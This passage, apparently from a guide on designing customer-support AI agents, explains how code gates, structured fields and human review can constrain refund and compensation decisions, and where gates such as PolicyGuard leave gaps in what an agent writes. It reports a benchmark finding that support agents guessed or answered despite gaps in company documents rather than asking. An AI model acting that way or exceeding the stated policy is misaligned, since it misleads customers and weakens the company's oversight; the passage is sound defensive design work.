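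If the answer is "unclear", the agent can ask "What would you like us to do?" but not "Would you like compensation?", which would break the rule. The gate also doesn't control what the agent writes. PolicyGuard has the same gap, because it checks only calls that change something. The airline would have to check outgoing messages too, or accept that the agent will occasionally be more generous than the policy allows.

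### When the answers conflict

The answers to the five questions sometimes conflict. An insured traveller who cancels and claims to be ill has a reason to lie, the airline has no record of the illness, and a wrong refund may be large. A field can't establish whether the traveller was ill, and a model reading the traveller's message can judge only whether the claim is plausible. The airline could ask for a doctor's note, have a model extract the name and dates into fields, let code compare them with the booking, and have a person approve large refunds. For small refunds, it might accept the traveller's word and check a sample later.

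When a field is reliable but too crude, the company can use it for only the clear cases. The shop could refund unopened goods automatically for 30 days, refuse everything after 60, and have staff decide in between. Staff could then refund some customers who return an unopened coat on day 35, but nobody could get a refund on day 90 by writing a persuasive message.

A useful precaution is to let a model's answer make the result stricter but not more generous. If the model wrongly finds a customer abusive, staff can correct the mistake the same day. If a model could waive the time limit for "exceptional circumstances", every customer would have a reason to find out which circumstances it accepts. The compensation rule can't follow this principle because a payment requires the model to answer "yes", so the airline limits the damage from a wrong answer with fixed amounts and eligibility checks.

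Code should also decide when to involve a person. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tested support agents on 668 tickets, found that they tended to guess when they should have asked a question, and to answer when the company's documents had gaps. An instruction to "ask a colleague if unsure" relies on the agent to recognise when it should ask, which these agents often failed to do. A gate can instead send a person every request in which a required field is "unknown", the model answered "unclear", or the amount exceeds a limit.

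The member of staff needs to see the fields, their sources and the customer's actual words, and should be able to overrule the model without needing the software to approve their reason. The shop should record the decision and the reason. Once staff have decided the same kind of case several times, such as the refund on a gift, the shop can write their answer into the rule and have code apply it from then on.
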